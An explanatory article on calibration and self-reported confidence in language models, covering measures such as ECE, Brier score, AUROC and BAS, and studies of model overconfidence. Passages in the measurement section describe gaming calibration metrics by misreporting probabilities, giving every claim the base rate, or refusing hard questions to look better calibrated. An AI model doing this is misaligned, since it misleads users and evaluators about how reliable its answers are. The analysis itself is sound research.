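# Confidence scores and status labels in AI systems: calibration, self-reported uncertainty and justification

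## What do confidence scores and status labels claim to tell us?

Many AI systems mark their outputs with a level of certainty. A chatbot may put a percentage after an answer, and a research tool may sort its findings into "established" and "speculative". Here, a claim is a single statement that can be true or false. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that a system gives as the probability that a claim is correct. A status label is a category from a fixed list, such as "probable", "contested" or "inferred", that describes the claim's standing.

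An AI system can state that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 without qualification, or it can add "85%" or the label "probable". The unqualified sentence is about the bridge, and a newspaper from the time would show whether it is right. Adding "85%" makes a second claim, about the first, which is harder to check. If the bridge had opened in 1931, the sentence would be false, but that alone would not make the 85% a mistake, because a system that gives 85% to many claims should be wrong about roughly one in seven of them. The score can therefore be checked only across many claims that were given 85%.

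The label "probable" also makes a claim about the statement it is attached to, but a less clear one. Most readers would take it to mean more likely than not, but the word doesn't specify how much more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put doubt into words, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That word seems to be an extreme case. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that a synthesis of 20 earlier studies covering 52 such expressions found that populations broadly agreed on most of them, with "possible" as the notable exception. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is a common one.

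### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often its claims are true. If it gives 80% to a hundred claims and about 80 of them are true, it is calibrated at that level. In symbols, with c for the score and Y equal to 1 when the claim is true, calibration requires Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every score p the system uses.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, whatever the scores' absolute values. A system that gives 60% to every true claim and 55% to every false one discriminates perfectly, because a cut-off at 58% would sort the claims without error. But it is badly calibrated, because all of the claims at 60% are true and none of those at 55% are.

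Conversely, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information about which answers to doubt. For example, an assistant that gets 70% of questions right could write "70%" after every answer. Good calibration is therefore no evidence of discrimination, and researchers' scoring formulas differ in which of the two they reward.

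### Where a language model's score comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. There are three common ways to get a confidence score from this process. Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate all three in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, using the question of who directed *Fight Club*.

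Token-probability scores use the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. For example, if a model is asked whether the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club" is "True" or "False" and gives "True" a probability of 75%, the score is 0.75. For a free-form answer of several tokens, the probabilities have to be combined. Multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores, so fifty tokens at 0.8 each score about 0.000014. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) computes by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiating the result. For the fifty tokens, this gives 0.8.

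Sampling agreement can be measured from the model's answers alone. The user asks the model the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 runs, its score is 0.95. If it comes back in 40, with Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, its score is 0.40. The runs differ because the software draws tokens at random, and the user can control how much they differ with two settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and the other setting restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. Keeling and Street note that a tight restriction would almost guarantee consistent answers, so 95% agreement means little unless the reader knows the settings. They suggest leaving both settings neutral, but say that even then they have no positive account of why the spread of answers should track a model's confidence.

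Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced this kind of score with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers 897 to 952 − 55, then writes "61%" as its confidence. The method works with any model that outputs language, and people with no technical background can read the result. But the model samples "61%" token by token, like any other text, so a second run may well give a different figure.

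The sources differ in what they demand of the user, as the survey by Lin and colleagues sets out:

| Source of the score | Access needed | Cost, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's token probabilities | About the same |
| Sampling agreement | Text output only | k times as much, for k samples |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | About the same, plus a few words of output |

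The choice of confidence score often depends on access to the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies selling a model through a programming interface frequently withhold its token probabilities. Their customers then have to either sample several answers and compare them or ask the model how confident it is.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that ten samples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about two cents per question on a set of medical exam questions, at the public prices of May 2026. At that rate, scoring a million claims would cost about $20,000. There is no obvious way to reduce this cost for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because each sample is a full run with its own reasoning (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*,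 2026).

Researchers have not settled whether the extra money buys a better score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probability preferable for less common questions, and a third found sampling agreement better than stated confidence. The paper itself found that the ranking can change with how one measures it, even when the answers stay the same.

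### Confidence in a wording and confidence in a fact

A more basic problem with token probability is that it applies to a string of text rather than to the fact the text states. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Rwanda gives 40% to "Kigali", 35% to "It's Kigali", 20% to "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" and 5% to everything else. No single answer gets more than 40%, because 95% of the probability is split among three ways of stating the same fact. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris", which agree on the fact but receive different token-level scores.

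Keeling and Street consider adding up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing for yes-or-no questions, and find that each way of doing this has a problem. Counting only "Yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". Even with those included, some probability falls on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the yes-words and no-words do not sum to 1. Dividing by their total corrects this, turning 60% for yes and 20% for no into 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 for yes. But it also discards "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rephrasing the question also changes the figures.

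These objections apply to treating token probability as a degree of belief in a claim, but token probability may still work as a warning signal. In a survey of work up to May 2025, Yang and colleagues find it unclear whether any of the more advanced methods robustly beats a simple score computed from token probabilities.

Sampling agreement can compare meanings directly if the answers are grouped by meaning before they are counted. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes answers that use the same symbols from answers that mean the same thing. Software does the grouping, though, and it makes mistakes. Hoche and colleagues tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general text-comparison model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was a copy with the key fact changed. A model built to judge whether one sentence follows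 from another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. Hoche and colleagues then trained a replacement that reads each answer together with the question, and it improved results in 120 of 126 test settings.

Even if the answers were grouped perfectly, the score would measure only how often they agree. If a model gives the same wrong date in nine runs out of ten, its score is 0.9.

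A language model also goes through post-training before a user sees its scores. This further training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it includes reinforcement learning from human ratings of the model's answers. Yang and colleagues report evidence that post-training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, so a finding about a model before post-training may not hold for the assistant that people use.

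### Uncertainty that information can and cannot remove

Two claims can share a score of 50% for different reasons. A model can do no better than 50% when asked whether a fair coin will land heads, even with more context or training data. It may also give 50% when asked whether a minor bridge opened before 1900, because its training text hardly mentioned the bridge, but a local archive would settle the question. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, or irreducible, and the second epistemic, or reducible.

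A standard way to separate irreducible uncertainty from uncertainty that more information could resolve is to compare several models that all fit the available data. Total uncertainty is the average uncertainty within each model plus the disagreement between them. If every model gives the coin a 50% chance of heads, there is no disagreement, and all of the uncertainty counts as irreducible. If half of the models give a 100% probability that the bridge opened before 1900 and the other half give 0%, the average is again 50%, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which more information should resolve. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, so there is no disagreement to measure. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then treats all of the model's uncertainty as irreducible, including the part that comes from lack of knowledge.

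The distinction affects what to do next, because a gap in knowledge calls for searching or asking someone better informed. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that a case like that of the evenly split models has maximal epistemic uncertainty when measured by disagreement, but close to none when measured by how many candidate models remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together across a wide range of methods, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a formal argument that the boundary inherently depends on the modeller.

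Conversation adds a case that fits neither kind of uncertainty well. "When did the bridge open?" has no single answer if the user has not said which bridge. The system can resolve this by asking the user, but not by learning more about bridges. Kirchhof and colleagues call this underspecification and want researchers to study it in its own right. A user who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether to search, ask a more precise question or accept the doubt.

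### Three questions behind one label

A reader who sees "probable" next to the claim about the Sydney bridge could take it as an indication of how likely the claim is, how good the evidence for it is, or whether the system is reporting its own state accurately.

The same probability can be based on strong or weak evidence. Someone who has flipped a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads 50%. Five heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but might well change the second's. Similarly, an 85% for the bridge could be based on a newspaper report with a smudged date or on a loose association between the bridge and the early 1930s. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists use separate scales for likelihood and for the strength of the evidence. Many lists of status labels mix the two, and a list that contains "probable", "well sourced"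 and "inferred" forces a choice between labels that can all be true of one claim.

Faithfulness is the match between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty. The term presupposes that the model has some internal state to report. Keeling and Street think it at least plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but find the current evidence inconclusive. Researchers often use something measurable, such as token probabilities, as a stand-in for internal uncertainty. According to a review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, there is a persistent gap between stated confidence and these measures, and stated confidence is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

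A model can be calibrated without being faithful. Keeling and Street quote an earlier observation that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. If the people in its training text tend to write "90% sure" about capitals and "60% sure" about medieval dates, and are right about that often, a model that copies the habit may give confidence scores that match its accuracy on average. Its score for any particular date would still be unrelated to what happened inside the model when it produced that date.

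Faithfulness does not guarantee calibration either. Suppose a model returns the same wrong year for the bridge in 99 runs out of 100 and outputs a confidence score of "99%". The score accurately describes how often the model gives that answer, but a reader who takes it as the chance that the answer is true will be badly wrong.

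## How is calibration measured, and what can the measures hide?

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim was true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most tests of language models already supply both. But they found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

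Suppose two systems assign confidence scores to the same 20 claims, of which 13 are true. System A gives 0.9 to 10 claims, 7 of them true, and 0.6 to the other 10, 6 of them true. System B gives 0.65 to all 20.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. System A has two points, at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6), and System B has one, at (0.65, 0.65). A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it, like A's first, show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. When scores take many values, researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot one point per bin.

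The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of claims in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of claims in bin m, N is the total, acc_m is the share of the bin's claims that were true, and conf_m is the bin's average score. System A has an ECE of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. System B has an ECE of 0, because 65% of its claims were true.

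### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. System A gets 0.245 and System B gets 0.2275.

The square matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p of being true but reports q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the expected penalty is

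p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score when it reports the probability it believes. The plain distance |q − y| is not a proper scoring rule because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

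In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the claims by score, and let a_k be the share of true claims in group k and a the share of true claims overall. Then

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and is subtracted from the score. The third depends only on the base rate, the overall share of true claims. For System A the sum is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. System B has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score is 0.2275.

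Weather forecasters predicting the same events share a base rate, but when language models score their own answers, the base rate is each model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always writes "95%" has a Brier score of 0.0475, far below System B's 0.2275, even though both are perfectly calibrated and neither separates true claims from false ones.

The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and poor discrimination, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, but some papers treat it as a measure of calibration alone. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in its test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a better Brier score (0.149 against 0.183), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was worse (0.141 against 0.110).

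### AUROC

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ and c⁻ are the scores of the correct and the incorrect answer. The twenty claims form 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of one true and one false claim. Under System A, the true claim has the higher score in 28 pairs, the two tie in 45, and the false claim has the higher score in 18. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555. Under System B every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected from chance.

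Papers sometimes print the formula without the half-credit for ties. Taken literally, that version would give System A 0.31 and System B 0. Ties are common because language models tend to write round numbers.

| | System A | System B | System A with 0.9 changed to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.245 | 0.2275 | 0.225 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.555 |

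System B looks better on two of the three measures, but it doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. System A's scores contain a little information, and replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would make it match or beat B on every measure. Replacing B's 0.65 with another number couldn't improve it in the same way, because all twenty claims would still share one score.

Researchers disagree about which property to prioritize. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) recommends that systems that act on confidence use scores that carry more information about correctness over scores with a lower ECE. The second position seems stronger when someone can correct the scores against known outcomes. A user who has to take "90%" at face value has more reason to care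 about calibration.

AUROC can also shift when task difficulty changes, even though it ignores the absolute values of the scores, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. On a test that mixes simple sums with obscure medieval dates, a system could get a high AUROC by giving every sum 0.95 and every date 0.3, even if it could not tell a correct date from a wrong one.

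### Bins and small samples

Binning can hide errors completely. Suppose a system gives 0.81 to ten claims, all of them true, and 0.89 to ten others, of which seven are true. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. If the bin is split at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.19, so the ECE is 0.19. The claims with the higher score were also less reliable. For a given set of results, merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. Two papers that use different bins may therefore report different ECEs for the same data.

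Very narrow bins don't solve the problem, because each holds too few claims. If a system's 80% claims are true 80% of the time, a bin of ten will still show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 claims, the average gap falls to about 0.01. System A's ECE of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence against it. Even if its 0.9 score were exactly right, seven or fewer of ten claims would be true about 7% of the time.

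One compromise is to choose the number of bins based on the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

If scores can take any value in a range, a test set will rarely contain two claims with exactly the same score, so nobody can observe how often claims scored at, say, 0.8137 are true. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) adapt a proof that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE without some assumption about the data. For scores spread around 0.5, any estimator will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some possible data source, however large the sample.

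Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the claims by score, multiplies each claim's error (y − c) by the next claim's error, and averages the products. In a calibrated system, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so the products average to zero. If the system is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, but it can miss miscalibration that alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence from one score to the next. The bound on its sampling error is also loose. With 1,000 claims and 95% probability, the bound is about 0.10, while a system that is overconfident by 0.2 everywhere has a squared ECE of only 0.04.

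Chance gaps also create an incentive to misreport. An honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities will still show some ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which this error is at least of the order of 1/√T for T forecasts, while a forecaster who misreports can reduce it to zero. One way is to track the results and, if more than 70% of the claims given 0.7 have turned out true, give 0.7 to some less likely claims to bring the share back down.

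A simpler trick is to give every claim the base rate as its confidence score, as System B does. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that this produces a lower error than honest forecasts on all previously known calibration measures, and it proposes a measure without this flaw. But *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that when forecasts come one after another, no measure can make honesty exactly optimal and also meet the basic requirements for detecting good and bad calibration.

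Researchers can show how uncertain their calibration figures are with the bootstrap, a common method that recomputes a measure on many random resamples of the test data. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which studies models that mark students' work, draws 1,000 resamples of whole students rather than single answers. Each student's related answers stay together, so the intervals aren't calculated as if those answers were independent.

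### Gaps that cancel

ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus average accuracy. But this difference can be close to zero when gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For example, on the paper's life-expectancy questions, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and an average accuracy of 54.2%, but its ECE was 0.029.

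ECE can also hide miscalibration when a test mixes topics. Suppose a system gives 0.8 to 100 legal claims, of which 60 are true, and to 100 geography claims, all of which are true. Since 160 of the 200 claims are true, the ECE is 0. But a lawyer who relies on the legal scores will be wrong 40% of the time instead of the expected 20%. Michael and colleagues found a real example, in which models were overconfident on logic problems and mostly underconfident on science questions. Measuring calibration separately for each topic would reveal the problem, provided that each topic has enough claims.

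High accuracy can also make careless confidence scores look good. If a model is right 97% of the time and writes "99%" after every answer, its ECE is only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about such deceptively low values.

### Refusals and wrong verdicts

A model that declines to answer gives no claim to score, so researchers have to decide how to treat refusals. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) computes ECE only over the questions a model answered. ffrench-Constant and colleagues object to leaving refusals out, because a model that refuses the hardest questions would look better calibrated than it is. In their test, the smallest GPT-5 model gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and many of the refusals across models were due to copyrighted text rather than doubt.

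They instead treat each refusal as a random guess among four options with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This isn't neutral either, because a model whose answers average 0.367, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's do, could improve its score by refusing more often, while a model averaging 0.103 would worsen its score.

Data cleaning can remove questions too. Michael and colleagues began with 230 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and kept 86 after cleaning. If the removed questions were harder or easier than the rest, the calibration figures come from a test of different difficulty than the researchers planned.

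Every measure also depends on answers being correctly marked as right or wrong. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence scores. Relabelling the answers removed this finding, because the software that originally marked them was biased by answer length, and the size of the bias varied between models.

### Scoring the decision to answer

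Confidence scores are often used in deciding whether to use an answer, ask a person or leave the question open. One way to measure their value is coverage at a fixed risk, which *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* defines as the share of cases that software can handle alone while its accuracy stays above a target. System A is better on this measure. With a target of 68%, it could handle the ten claims at 0.9, of which 70% are true, while System B could handle none, since any cut-off accepts or rejects all twenty of its claims together.

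*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to every level of risk. Its Behavioral Alignment Score uses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 4 points at t = 0.8 and 19 points at t = 0.95. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected gain is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The evaluator therefore accepts an answer when its confidence score is at least t.

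Which system is better now depends on the stakes. At t = 0.5, both answer all twenty claims and gain 6 points each. At t = 0.65, System A answers only the ten claims it rated 0.9 and gains about 1.4 points, while System B answers all twenty and breaks even. At t = 0.8, A still answers those ten and loses 5 points, while B abstains and loses nothing.

BAS averages the result over all thresholds. With s as the confidence score, the formula becomes

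correct answer: s
wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

System A averages 0.22 and System B 0.28, so A loses more from overconfidence than it gains from discrimination. If A reported 0.7 instead of 0.9, its average would rise to 0.286, just above B's 0.283. Honest reporting again gives the best expected score. That score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero at s = p.

BAS differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 increases its Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but lowers its BAS from −1.4 to −3.6. Wu and colleagues show the effect with two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97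 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

Their simplest illustration of the same point is less sound because it compares two invented models by the average of |s − y|, which they call an unbinned calibration error. This is the plain distance that rewards exaggeration, and it would give the perfectly calibrated System B an error of 0.455.

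BAS scores also depend on how confidence is capped and how thresholds are weighted. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A cap of 0.999999 would allow a loss of 12.8, and a model that often writes "100%" could look much worse for that reason alone. The standard version weights every threshold equally, but an error can do far more harm in a hospital than in a quiz app, so Wu and colleagues also offer weighted versions. They found that BAS closely tracked log loss, an older proper scoring rule that takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Log loss can also expose extreme overconfidence, though it penalizes extreme underconfidence just as heavily.

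In BAS, the evaluator applies the threshold, so a good result shows that the scores would be useful to someone who acts on them, but not that the model would abstain at the right time on its own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested whether models do so by raising the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence, ECE and Brier scores stayed about the same, but the models failed to use that confidence to abstain when the higher penalty made abstaining the better choice.

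## How reliable is the confidence that models state?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The size of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and many models state too little confidence on easy questions.

### Early findings

The first results were encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could express calibrated confidence in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that asking chatbots for a probability gave useful scores. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize a 2024 paper by Miao Xiong and colleagues as finding that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

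Researchers disagree about whether models know their limits partly because they measure confidence in different ways. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) separates studies that infer a model's uncertainty from those that ask the model to state it. The two methods can give different results for the same model. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 2,487 American medical exam questions. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more often above 80% when they were right.

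Later studies have confirmed that a model's stated confidence gives some information about whether its answer is correct, and that it is usually too high. Their results differ more on whether better models are better calibrated.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues published their study in May 2026. They had registered their research plan before running it, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Five of the 11 models they studied were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

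Across all six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the paper's per-model results by the number of questions in each set gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap. The gap varies widely between sets. The figures below are simple averages of those per-model results over the 11 models.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
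|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles from the law school exam | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval: judging ready-made answers | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ: true-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval: guessing a person's age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ: science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN: questions about a reading passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Testing only the science and reading questions would have made language models look underconfident overall.

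How hard a task is depends on the model. Seven of the 11 models solved 29% to 45% of the logic puzzles, yet stated 78% confidence on average. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models solved 95% to 97% of the same puzzles and stated 94%. The first group was therefore overconfident by about 41 points, while the second was slightly underconfident.

For HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers gave each model a question with an answer already attached, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. In fact, 52.1% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 95.7%, while o3's averaged 53.8%. But o3 was far from calibrated elsewhere. On the reading questions, it stated 75.6% confidence and was right 97.7% of the time.

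The researchers dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. This may have removed some useful expressions of doubt.

### LifeEval

Most question sets only show whether an answer was right, so researchers have to judge a question's difficulty from how well models or people do on it. In LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed for their study, the probability that an answer is right is known. In a typical question, the model has to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and state how likely its guess is to be within five years of the truth.

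The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the probability of dying at each age. From these, the researchers can calculate the true probability that a guess g is within r years:

P = Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here S_i is the probability that the person lives to age i, given their sex and current age, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The allowed error r is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a larger r makes the question easier without changing its subject. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can know when a particular person will die.

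With a one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Stated confidence thus rose by 46 points between the two margins, while the chance of being right rose by 82.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were hardly better, with an average success probability of 54.2% against 52.8%. The difference was in the confidence they stated, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models.

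The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence grows with difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the success probability of the best possible guess. A slope of 0 would mean that overconfidence stays the same however hard the question is. A model that made good guesses but gave every question the same confidence would have a slope of roughly 1. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so it stated about the same confidence whether the margin was one year or 20 years.

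The life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each written explanation for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Each of these three models had only 35 to 45 answers with no sign of memorization, too few to say much about the models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 such answers out of 751, and its ECE on those was still 0.037. Memorization therefore can't fully explain the reasoning models' advantage. But the reasoning models also differ from the others in size, age and developer, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself caused the improvement.

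### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This explanation does not depend on vanity or wishful thinking, in people or in machines.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on average, but its confidence moves only half as far from that average as its accuracy does. It will look underconfident on questions it gets right 90% of the time, where it will state 80%, and overconfident on questions it gets right 50% of the time, where it will state 60%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, in which an imperfect signal stays closer to its average than the quantity it tracks.

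The effect can also be an artefact of sorting questions by how well the respondents happened to do. Some questions then look hard only because respondents were unlucky, and confidence on them seems too high. LifeEval rules this out because its difficulty comes from life tables.

The chat models' confidence on LifeEval was about 14 points too high on average. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because a noisy signal could still have the right average. Michael and colleagues suggest that a system also makes mistakes because it lacks relevant facts without knowing it, and that its confidence can't account for these gaps. They add that human raters may have rewarded confident answers during post-training.

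### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests mostly newer models. A quarter of its 200 private questions involve imagining physical scenes, a quarter require exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for particular words in well-known books. The rest ask for facts that are meant to be unknowable to anyone who wasn't there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The 15 models were five versions of GPT-5, six Claude models and four Gemini models, and each answered every question three times.

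Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Its confidence scores were mostly either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether it was right. Five models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser's 0.1875: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

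That comparison makes some of the five look worse than they are, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. System B also scored worse than 0.1875, even though it was perfectly calibrated. A fairer test compares each model's score with the one it would get by stating its own average accuracy after every answer. Claude Opus 4.1 beats that baseline (0.191 against 0.220), as does Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227 against 0.239). Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matches it. Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse (0.367 against 0.247).

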